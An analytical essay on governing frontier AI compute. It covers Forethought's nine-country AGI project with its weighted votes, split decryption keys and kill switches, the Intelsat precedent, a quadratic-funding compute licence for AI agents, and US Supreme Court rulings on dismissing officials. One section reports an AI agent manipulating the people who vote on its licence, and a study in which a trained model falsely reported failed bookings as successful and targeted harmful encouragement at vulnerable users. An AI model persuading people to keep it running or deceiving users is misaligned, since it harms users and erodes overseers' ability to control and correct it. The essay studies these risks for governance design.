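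The opposite could happen if the project measured two-thirds against all the equity, including shares without votes. If only the founders could vote, they would have 67 points and need 66.7 to pass a major decision, so any ally with more than a third of a point could block it. Forethought's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests that Forethought did not intend the votes to be rescaled, but the draft has no rule either way. Negotiators could avoid the problem by fixing each country's votes separately from its shares.

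### Six keys and nine switches

Each founder would hold one part of the key to the model's encrypted weights, and six founders would have to combine their parts to decrypt them. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is the point where a secret curve crosses the vertical axis and each holder gets a different point on the curve. Six points are enough to determine the curve, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

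The parts have equal weight, so the United States would be one holder in nine. Any six of the eight allies (28 possible groups) could decrypt the weights without it. The voting rule forbids anyone to release the weights unless the United States agrees, but six allies with a copy of the encrypted file could do so anyway. The United States would need at least five allies to decrypt a stored model, however many votes it had.

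The split key protects the model best while it is in storage. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so once six members have rebuilt the key, whoever controls the machines might be able to copy the key or the weights. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Secure hardware might prevent this copying, and Forethought proposes the split key only "if technically feasible". But a key that the members rebuild once is a much weaker check than a compute licence they would have to keep renewing.

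The kill switches are meant to cover this gap. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to them in case the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. It does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, the project could run only while all nine allowed it, a threshold of 9 of 9, and New Zealand's prime minister, for example, could shut down data centres in Texas. This would stop many runs that should go ahead. It would also let any ally influence ordinary decisions, where the allies' votes otherwise have no effect, by threatening to switch the project off unless it got its way.

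A rule that several leaders must act together would make such threats harder. The rule could not require American consent, since the switches are meant to stop the United States. It could let any four founders shut the project down, the same number that can block a major decision.

No matter how many leaders must agree to use a shutdown switch, it is easiest to defeat where the allies would most need it, because a government that takes over a data centre on its own soil can cut the line that carries the shutdown signal. Expiring compute licences would not have this weakness. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. An ally could then withdraw its contribution but not stop the project.

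The draft treaty contains neither the split key nor the switches. A government that signed it as written would get only the votes.

### Governments that answer to different voters

The split key offers a way to avoid choosing between keyholders who answer to voters and those who are insulated from them. Each of the nine keyholders would be an elected government that its own voters could remove. But an American majority could not remove the German or Japanese keyholder, so a would-be autocrat who won one election would get only one of the six parts needed to use the key.

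Forethought makes a similar argument for a coalition. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random. Each member also has reason to insist on checks, because it fears domination by the others. This argument works well for a rule that requires six of nine governments, but not for ordinary decisions, over which the American president has all the power.

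The nine governments would not be fully independent either. Several rely on the United States for their defence, and a president could pressure them, though they would have some leverage too. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States cannot currently replace the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential equipment for chip factories. But it notes that this dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI, which is when the allies would most need the leverage.

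Voters in the nine countries would also have little basis for judging how their leaders used these powers. They would choose a government mainly for other reasons. The plan has no rule on publishing the project's votes, so a prime minister could help approve a dangerous model without the public finding out.

Most people would have no say, because fewer than one in ten live in the nine founding countries. Forethought concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The equity reserved for countries in good standing would be divided half by population and half equally among countries. Under this formula India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get roughly 1% of the project's total equity, and it would have no guaranteed vote unless it joined.

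The main defence is that the United States would refuse anything more equal and build AGI alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to be in effect a world government, so avoiding autocracy matters more than including everyone. It argues that expanding representation from one ruler to a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while expanding it from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one.

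On that scale, however, the coalition achieves very little. The nine founders have just over twice the population of the United States, or about a third of an order of magnitude more. So the case for including the eight allies has to rest on their ability to stop an American autocrat, which depends on the disputed details of the votes, keys and switches.

Forethought also argues that worldwide democracy could make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But people's opinions about how to run their own country are weak evidence of how their governments would vote on AI.

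One reader objected online that the plan would create a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, because they would have 67% of the votes. All nine founders together would have 67%, and in the main proposal the Five Eyes would also be one founder short of the six they would need. But the reader was right that the United States could make most decisions against everyone else's wishes. The reader also doubted that China would accept such a small role, or that Europeans would trust Washington after the dispute over Greenland.

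A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many members might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make it undesirable. Splitting the key helps protect stored weights, since a thief would need six parts, but it doesn't reduce the risk of leaks from engineers and data centres in nine countries. However, member countries would have less reason to build their own frontier model or steal one.

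The plan's author has become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. He also worries that an international bureaucracy would make bad decisions and that a central project would concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated companies.

A government that wanted a central project without foreign partners would need a different check. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Forethought's draft leaves that decision to the American majority. But Congress could change the law that gave the board its authority, whereas no American institution can take away another government's part of a key.

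### How Intelsat's members rewrote the votes

Intelsat is useful evidence because the United States began with a majority in it and later gave that majority up. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it wanted an international one, mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It negotiated first with a small group of allies to save time.

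The interim agreement of 1964 based votes on international telephone traffic. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists starting shares of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and less for the others. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States could not fall below 50.6%.

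Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 more, which was 32% of the votes the other members held at the start. Forethought's two-thirds rule is almost the same, since the United States would need 14.7 of the other 48 points, or 31%.

Intelsat also had a way to break deadlocks. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes needed for some urgent matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could delay the United States on those matters for two months but not stop it. Forethought's plan has no such provision. A deadlock over a major decision would leave a model undeployed until the deadlock ended. That is safer than letting deployment go ahead without agreement, but it could push an impatient majority to reclassify the decision as an ordinary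 one.

Forethought reports that Intelsat's members in fact made most decisions unanimously, so the weights probably mattered more in bargaining than in actual votes.

The allies had accepted the American majority in return for a promise to negotiate permanent rules, meant to take effect by January 1970. The United States expected its technical lead to shrink and was willing to give up later influence for a quick start and control over the early choice of satellite. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, later told COMSAT History that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States", and that the central issue was whether and how to internationalise it. The breakthrough came in 1970 with a compromise from Japan and Australia. The new rules took effect only in February 1973, three years late, and the delay favoured the United States because the interim rules stayed in force until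 then.

Intelsat's permanent agreement, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, limited any one member of the board to 40% of the votes and shared the excess equally among the rest. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however many votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, which would have needed three others to stop them. The United States lost its veto because a decision had to meet only one of these tests. Forethought's plan keeps the American veto by requiring major decisions to meet both of its tests.

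Under the agreement, the chair also decided whether a question was substantive, and therefore which rule applied. Two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the chair. A similar rule in the AGI treaty would stop the United States from using its majority to classify a decision as ordinary.

Votes continued to follow use of the satellites, and by 1996 the American share of the investment had fallen to 19%, still the largest, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Members of the International Monetary Fund also have weighted votes, but changing the weights requires 85% of the vote, which gives the United States a veto. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that this requirement is blocking reform. Refusing weighted votes has drawbacks too. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea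 mining, refused them, and the United States never joined.

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy, who studied Intelsat among other bodies, attributes such differences to competition. In Stanford APARC's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, he says that institutions with competitors tend to adjust or collapse as members leave, while those without can resist change and remain relevant. Intelsat's members could hope to launch their own satellites, and from the 1970s many did.

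The AGI project would be much harder to leave, because Forethought wants it to have a monopoly and its members would have stopped training their own frontier models. The draft treaty's deadline for permanent rules is five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. The treaty has no provision for what happens if talks on those rules fail, and the United States, which would have a veto over any amendment, might by then have AGI running in its own data centres.

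## A proposed compute licence decided by the people an AI agent affects

In Forethought's plan, ordinary people could influence the AI only by electing a government that held part of the key. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving people more direct influence over AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making bookings or allocating electricity. The people an agent affects would pay into a market for or against it, and the result would decide whether its chips got a compute licence. The proposal, published in August, is a mathematical model, not a working system.

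### How the vote works

The process repeats each time a licence expires:

1. Outside certifiers set a safety ceiling, which is the most compute the agent may use. The deployer (the company or public body that runs the agent) announces the other thresholds and posts a bond.
2. Until a deadline, people with verified identities pay in on either side. They use a currency that the agent cannot hold, so it cannot pay for its own support.
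3. A formula turns each side's payments into a score called effective support.
4. If the agent passes, it gets a compute licence for a set amount.

If people on one side pay amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's effective support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The formula comes from quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) as a way to distribute public or charitable money. People tend to give too little to projects that benefit many others, because each hopes the rest will pay. Quadratic funding makes up the shortfall from a central fund, adding most where many people have each given a little. A project gets 100 if one donor gives 100, but 10,000 if 100 donors give 1 each. Chandra and colleagues use the formula only to calculate scores, so no fund has to pay the extra 9,900.

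In their example, five people pay 4 each to support an agent and one person pays 36 to stop it. The objector pays more than the backers' combined 20. But the backers' effective support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector's is 6² = 36, so the backers win.

To get a licence, an agent must be within the limits the certifiers consider safe. The effective support for it must also reach a minimum, called the participation floor, and exceed the effective support against it by a set margin. The margin is higher for an agent that is not yet running than for one that is.

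Suppose the floor is 50, the margin to start is 40 and the margin to continue is 10. The agent in the example has net support of 100 − 36 = 64, so it can start. If the objector pays 75 in the next round, net support falls to 25, enough to continue but not to start. If the objector pays 95, net support falls to 5 and the agent stops. The gap between the margins keeps an agent from switching on and off whenever opinion shifts slightly, but it also favours agents that are already running.

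The licence covers either the safety ceiling or an amount that rises with net support, whichever is smaller. If each point of net support added one hour of computing and the ceiling was 50 hours, the agent would get 50 hours in the first round and 25 in the second. A sponsor, which could be the platform that hosts the agent, may increase the hours per point, but neither sponsors nor voters can raise the ceiling.

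The default outcome is that the agent stops. If hardly anyone pays in, it misses the participation floor, even if nobody objects.

### What a majority can do to a minority

The formula protects a large group of people from a rich individual, but it can also work against a minority. If 100 backers pay 1 each, their effective support is 10,000. To match them, 50 objectors must pay 4 each, because (50 × √4)² is also 10,000, and their total of 200 is twice what the backers pay. Ten objectors would have to pay 100 each, or 1,000 in total. The number of objectors needed to block a compute licence therefore depends on how much they can afford, whereas a k-of-n threshold fixes that number.

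The margins do little to protect a minority in a large community, because they are fixed amounts and effective support grows with the square of the number of people. Suppose everyone pays 1 and the margin to start is 1,000. A group of 31 could not start an agent even if nobody objected, since 31² is 961. But if 1,000 people supported an agent and 999 opposed it, net support would be 1,999, which is enough to start it.

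A small payment can mean that someone cares little or has little money, and the formula treats both cases the same. If the person who paid 36 is rich, it is reasonable to discount the payment. But if everyone in the example is equally well off and pays what the decision is worth to them, the vote approves an agent that brings its backers benefits worth 20 and does one person harm worth 36.

Quadratic funding was supposed to avoid this. In Buterin and colleagues' model, someone who values extra funding for a project nine times as much as a neighbour does pays 81 times as much and, because influence grows with the square root of payment, gets nine times the influence. In Chandra and colleagues' result, people pay at most what the decision is worth to them. The objector, who cares nine times as much as each backer, pays nine times as much and gets only three times the influence. So the original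 argument that quadratic funding spends money efficiently does not carry over to the licence, and Chandra and colleagues do not claim that it does. They accept that willingness to pay differs from welfare and that the formula only partly corrects for wealth.

### What the authors prove

According to the main theorem, if everyone acts in their own interest, an agent gets its licence exactly when the two sides' figures meet the floor and the margin. Each side's figure is the total its members are willing to pay, multiplied by an "effective number" of people. That number is 1 when only one person is willing to pay anything, and equals the size of the group when all its members would pay the same. In the example, the backers' figure is 5 × 20 = 100 and the objector's is 1 × 36 = 36.

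Chandra and colleagues also show that people harmed by the agent gain nothing by paying in on its side. People who benefit from the agent likewise gain nothing by paying in against it, provided that their payment and any bonus they could earn from a refusal total no more than the agent is worth to them. The paper shows that paying early is usually best, because early payers get a larger bonus if the agent is refused.

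The theorem assumes that everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else, and that people settle on an outcome that no group of objectors could overturn by paying more. It also assumes that nobody will stake more than the decision is worth to them, an assumption Chandra and colleagues take from earlier work on crowdfunding.

That last assumption is doubtful for objectors because of the refund rules. If the agent is refused a licence, everyone, including the objectors, gets their money back with a bonus. A rich objector who barely cares about the agent could therefore stake slightly more than 10,000 against 100 backers who had paid 1 each, and get it all back. A business rival of the deployer could do this every round if it or one of its owners counted as an affected party.

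Objectors who expect to lose have the opposite problem. If the agent runs, the system spends everyone's payments on compute and oversight, so the objectors' money helps fund the agent they opposed. They would do better to pay almost nothing, but the proof treats them as losing nothing when they pay in full.

*Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (Damle, Moti, Chandra and Gujar, 2019), the forerunner of this design, proposed different refunds. In its example, a town is deciding whether to build a rubbish dump. Objectors pay if they stop the dump and get their money back with a bonus if they fail. A similar rule might fix the licence market, but people would then have to pay to prevent harm to themselves.

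### Who sets the limits

In this design, experts decide how much compute would be safe, and the public decides whether the agent is worth having within that limit. This protects against one kind of capture, since a majority cannot vote for more compute than the experts allow. But the public doesn't vote on several other decisions either.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who counts as affected | Not specified |
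| The safety ceiling | Outside certifiers, not named |
| The participation floor and the margins | The deployer |
| Whether the agent runs, and with how much compute below the ceiling | The people who pay in |
| Signing the licence | Representatives of those affected, a regulator or an escrow agent |
| Whether the agent caused harm | An audit or a court-like process, with an appeal |

Chandra and colleagues take the ceiling as given, based on safety tests and fixed limits, and do not discuss who would appoint the certifiers who set it or how anyone could remove them. If the certifiers set the ceiling too high, voters can still refuse the agent, as long as they notice the danger, but they can do nothing about a ceiling of zero. If a president could replace the certifiers at will, the ceiling would not protect against that president's supporters.

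The deployer has an interest in a low participation floor, so someone else should set it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that an independent body could run the system where a regulator made it compulsory. That body would be a better choice than the deployer to set the floor.

The proposal also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key has the real authority. A keyholder who disliked the result of the public vote could still let the licence lapse. The vote therefore adds a condition for approval but does not settle how to choose keyholders or hold them to account.

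Control of the list of voters matters just as much. If the objector who paid 36 could register as three people paying 12 each, the objector's effective support would rise from 36 to 108, enough to beat the five backers. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) examines this trick in online organisations that vote with digital tokens and do not check identities. It calculates that under square-root voting an attacker could spend about $75,000 to win a vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, with $300 million at stake. Verified identities would stop people from registering twice, but someone could still give two friends money to pay in. Buterin and colleagues consider such collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding.

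The rules on harm leave some victims without full compensation. The deployer loses its bond if the agent causes verified harm, but the money goes only to people who had paid in against the agent. Victims who could not afford to object, or had not heard of the vote, would get nothing. A deployer that keeps to the terms of the licence can lose no more than its bond, so if the harm exceeded that amount, the victims would bear the rest of the cost.

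### An agent that campaigns for its own licence

Chandra and colleagues regard manipulation as the main unsolved problem. Unlike a publicly funded park, an AI agent can try to persuade the people who decide whether it keeps running. It might argue its own case, hide its mistakes or behave especially well before a vote.

Experiments suggest that open persuasion could work. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid British adults to talk to an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. In the larger of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. It worked mainly on people who already sympathised with the cause.

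That is a particular problem for this formula, because an agent's users are likely to sympathise with the agent, and even tiny payments add a lot of support when many people make them. If an agent with 100 backers paying 1 each persuaded 20 more people to pay the same, its effective support would rise by 44%, from 10,000 to 14,400.

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten of those with the covert chatbot never encountered an argument about basic income.

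An agent's users would have a reason to ask it about a vote on its licence, so the subject would come up more easily. A deployer could forbid the agent to discuss the vote, and auditors could check by asking it about the vote themselves. The agent could still win people over through its ordinary work. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. It learned to tell them that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another test, only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, and the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. Nobody had told it to manipulate anyone. Training an agent on the results of its licence votes could have the same effect.

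People may also defend an AI model out of attachment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the model within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found that about 27% of 1,482 posts expressed a personal bond with the model, such as friendship. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

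OpenAI made both decisions itself. In a licence market, the remaining users could have paid to keep GPT-4o, and few others would have had much reason to pay against it, so the result would have depended on the participation floor. It is also hard to tell whether such votes would be manipulated. Chandra and colleagues define manipulation as a change in what people think the agent is worth, but people's views also change when they use an agent and find it helpful.

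The proposed partial remedies are to base compensation on verified harm instead of popularity, keep the agent's work separate from the running of the vote, and treat a halt as a pause for review. None of these stops an agent from winning votes it does not deserve.

### What this means for frontier compute

Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their design because they think a market is inappropriate for it and the safety limits must take priority. The design suits agents that affect a definable community, cause only reversible harm and produce checkable results. They list a city's electricity grid and a shared scientific laboratory as good candidates, and general-purpose chatbots and weapons as poor ones.

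Training a frontier model fails most of these tests. It could affect almost everyone, including people in countries with no part in the decision. Nobody knows beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do, so people could not judge what it would be worth to them. If someone steals the finished weights, voters cannot get them back by refusing the next licence.

For frontier training, then, the certifiers would decide alone, without a public vote. A vote could still be useful later, for example if a city wanted to use an agent built on an approved model to manage its electricity. Residents could vote to stop that agent without having to judge whether the underlying model might help someone build a weapon. The public could influence frontier training only through the choice of certifiers or the rules they apply. Elected politicians could appoint the certifiers, or citizens chosen by lot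 could advise on how much risk to accept, but the design has no procedure for either.

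## Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook: which US officials can be protected from dismissal

An American law that gave keyholders or certifiers power over frontier training would have to specify who could dismiss them. For ninety years, Congress's standard way to insulate such officials was to put them on a commission and allow their dismissal only for cause. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keep its protection. A board that signed compute licences would resemble the FTC much more than the Federal Reserve.

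### The rule of 1935

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The statute let a president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so a president who disliked a commissioner's decisions had to wait for the term to run out.

Franklin Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner with about five years left to serve, to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt.

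To do so, the justices had to narrow their own decision of nine years earlier. In *Myers v. United States*, they had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, because he must control the people who carry out the laws. They now described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, with no executive power at all. By 1988 the Court had conceded that this description was doubtful even for the FTC of 1935. But the protection from dismissal survived, and Congress gave it to the heads of dozens of agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

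### The argument for at-will removal

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any fault. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, based his answer on democratic accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot do all the work alone and so needs officers to use that power on his behalf. Voters hold the president responsible for how officers use it, and he can fairly be held responsible only for people he can dismiss. James Madison told the first Congress in 1789 that this created a "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president on the community. Roberts concluded that for-cause protection breaks this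 chain, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The theory includes an objection to committees. In the 1780s, most American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the framers of the Constitution thought this had worked badly. Alexander Hamilton argued that when several people share a power, each can blame the others and the public cannot tell whom to punish. His objection is especially strong against a shared cryptographic signature that hides which five of nine keyholders approved a run. Recorded votes would only partly answer it, because the public would know which keyholders to blame but still could not remove them.

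Roberts also denied that insulating an agency takes the politics out of it. In his view, officials whom the president cannot dismiss often become more subservient to Congress. He supported this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the three dissenters. He also saw no workable limit to Slaughter's proposed rule, which would let Congress restrict removal whenever this was reasonable. Under that rule, he reasoned, Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

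### The argument for insulation

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor starts from the fact that the Constitution's only explicit provision for removing officials is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Since 1887, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had agreed that some commissions should have members protected from dismissal, and she would have left that choice to them.

She accepted that officials should be answerable, but argued that a government also needs continuity and impartiality, and that at-will removal damages both. An official who can be fired for any reason has an incentive to flatter the president. She cited Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unchecked removal power would turn officers into the president's "mere tools and creatures".

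She argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

Sotomayor also pointed out that presidents had plenty of influence over the FTC before the ruling. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and filled its vacancies, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

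### How much of this reaches the voters

In Madison's chain, the president's hold over officials is much stronger than the voters' hold over the president. A president can dismiss an unprotected official immediately, while voters can remove a president only once every four years, judging his whole record at once, and not at all in his second term. An unprotected official therefore answers first to the president, and to voters only as far as the president shares their opinion or fears it.

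A president's power to dismiss keyholders may give voters considerable control over a prominent question when an election is ahead. If keyholders held up a popular medical project, a president who could replace them would probably do so, and voters would get what they wanted sooner than they would from an insulated board. But voters would have almost no control over a secret technical approval, because people cannot punish a decision they have not heard about. Roberts's theory depends on the public being able to see who did what, and the public could not see that in the AI review framework the White House completed five weeks after his opinion.

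The majority treats the president as the voters' agent. The chain of accountability from voters through the president to officials is therefore weakest when a president stops acting for the voters and wants a computation to help him stay in power, which is the case a keyholder board is supposed to guard against.

But an official whom nobody can dismiss doesn't answer to voters either, and Humphrey's own case shows the risk of insulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority but wrote separately, recounted that Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, that his main qualification for the job was loyalty to his party, and that he had close connections with timber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection would have kept him in office for years after voters had voted his party out. It protects whoever holds the post, including someone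 an industry had captured before the appointment.

Roberts's remark about Congress can also support insulation. If insulated officials tend to follow Congress, they still answer to elected politicians, just different ones. That is an advantage for a body meant to check the president. The FTC's changing priorities suggest that elections still influence a protected agency, but more slowly, as members' terms end. This delay is harmful when the agency is wrong, but it would provide most of a keyholder board's protection against a sudden seizure of power.

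Gorsuch also worried that the president now controls all the powers Congress gave these agencies, which include writing rules and judging disputes as well as enforcing the law. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency but not a coordinated campaign by several. Congress will also find it hard to take the powers back. It can grant a power by a simple majority, but the president can veto a bill to withdraw it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress would have the same difficulty withdrawing a power over AI keys.

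### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Lisa Cook's term on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors runs to 2038. In August 2025, a housing official accused her of claiming two homes at once as her main residence, before she joined the board, to get cheaper loans. She has denied mortgage fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). Less than half an hour after the official posted the accusation, Trump wrote on social media that she must resign, and five days later he purported to fire her. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before.

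The administration did not challenge the law under which a Federal Reserve governor may be removed only "for cause". Justice Clarence Thomas did, in dissent, and Roberts answered him with a historical argument. The first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely independent of the president. Private shareholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors. Hamilton had argued that people would not trust a bank's credit if they suspected politicians of using it for short-term ends. Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in this tradition. It sets its own budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help set interest rates.

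Thomas called the result a contradiction. He wrote that the early banks had no governmental power, whereas the Board of Governors makes binding rules, imposes fines and bans people from banking, the kind of powers that made the FTC executive. When the Court first signalled an exception in May 2025, Kagan wrote in dissent that it "poses a puzzle", because the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same constitutional basis as other agencies' (reported by Banking Dive). Roberts replied that a tradition can grow with the economy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause turmoil in world markets.

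The exception therefore gives little help to a new agency, which would have no precedent like the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791. Keyholders could argue that political control might do harm, but Sotomayor made that argument for the FTC and lost.

### What remains open about Cook

The Court held that Trump had not followed a proper procedure in trying to dismiss Cook, because a governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post provided none of these. The mortgage documents were not in the court record. The Court did not decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook. He may try again with a proper procedure, and she may then challenge his reasons in court.

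The justices did not fully define "cause". They rejected both the administration's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough and Cook's view that only ineligibility or misconduct in office counts. The threshold is "substantial", and depends on how serious the alleged fault is and how closely it relates to the job. A court must ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or is an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable. The ruling came on an emergency application, before any trial, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) treats it as a holding that the protection is constitutional.

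For keyholders, whether an official stays in office during a lawsuit matters nearly as much as the ruling. A lower court's order kept Cook in office, but the Supreme Court suspended the order that would have restored Slaughter and did not decide her case until fifteen months after she was fired. A company could start and finish a large training run in that time, so a protected keyholder who was out of office during the lawsuit could win too late to affect it.

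### Could the Federal Reserve hold the keys?

Giving AI keys to the Federal Reserve would be risky, even though it is the one regulator whose heads the Supreme Court has expressly allowed to keep their protection from dismissal. In *Cook*, the Court upheld the bank's present powers, but added in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

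The footnote does not forbid such a transfer. A supporter could argue that large AI systems will affect employment and prices, which the bank must consider when setting interest rates. But a court would probably reject that reasoning because it would cover almost any economic regulation. The attempt might also damage the bank by giving a president who wanted control of the keys a new reason to challenge the governors' protection. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that important questions remain about how much executive power the bank can use while its governors are protected.

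### Would signing a compute licence be executive power?

No court has considered a keyholder board, but there is a strong inference that it would use executive power. The Supreme Court held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a keyholder would apply a statute to a company and decide whether its chips may run. Gorsuch's examples of agency power include licensing broadcasters, and Sotomayor expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to come under the president's control.

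Doing mechanical work would not protect keyholders from dismissal, even if they only confirm that a model has passed somebody else's test. The Portland postmaster's work was fairly mechanical too, and the president could still dismiss him. Giving the keys to people who already hold other protected offices would not help either. In the 1790s, the chief justice sat on a commission that managed the national debt, and Roberts wrote that the president could have removed him from the commission, though not from the Court.

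If Congress created an insulated board and lost in court, the result could be worse than having no board. The Court usually strikes out the removal protection and leaves the agency in place, so the president would control a board that still had power over the country's chips. Congress could try to prevent this with a clause under which the board's powers lapse if courts strike down its protection. It would then have to decide whether chips that require a licence would all stop or all run freely after the lapse.

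### Other places to put the keys

| Who holds the keys | Could the president dismiss them at will? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of a new federal commission | Yes | Settled for executive power; an inference that signing is such a power |
| Federal Reserve governors | No | Settled for their present powers, doubtful for AI keys |
| Lower-ranking federal officials | Perhaps not | Open |
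| Federal judges with life tenure | No | Settled, but it is open whether they could sign licences |
| Judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court | Perhaps not | The Court expressly left this open |
| A body that serves Congress | No, if it only investigates and reports | Largely settled, but an inference that it could not sign |
| State officials | No | Inference |
| Private trustees | No, if the scheme is voluntary | Inference |
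| Foreign governments | No | Inference |

*Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies. According to Jones Day, it does not directly address protection for junior officers and civil servants, but makes it possible to argue that the president may dismiss them too. Even if their protection survives, the president can replace their superior, who could probably order them to sign. Presidents can also move posts out of the protected civil service, and Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that covers tens of thousands of them.

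Judges with life tenure are the best-insulated officials in the country, and they already approve search warrants before the police act. But courts mainly decide disputes between opposing parties. Routinely deciding unopposed licence applications would look like administration, and a challenger could object on that ground.

Who has to go to court also matters. Under Anthropic's October bill, the government would have to persuade a judge to block a model. That protects companies against a president who restricts too much, but it wouldn't stop a president from letting a dangerous model run, because he can tell his lawyers not to bring the case. To prevent that, the law would have to require the developer to get a judge's permission before running the model.

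Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, such as investigating and reporting. Such an agency could test models, inspect the keyholders' records and publish its findings, but it probably could not hold a key. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled that a single house of Congress cannot overrule an executive decision, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A congressional committee that held a key would have a power much like the veto that the Court struck down.

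The president does not appoint state officials, and states can divide executive power among several people. California, for instance, could require its own board to approve large AI runs in data centres in the state. But companies could build elsewhere, and Congress could override the state's law, as Anthropic's bill would override some existing state laws. If Congress instead gave state officials keys under a federal law, challengers would argue that people outside the president's control were carrying out that law.

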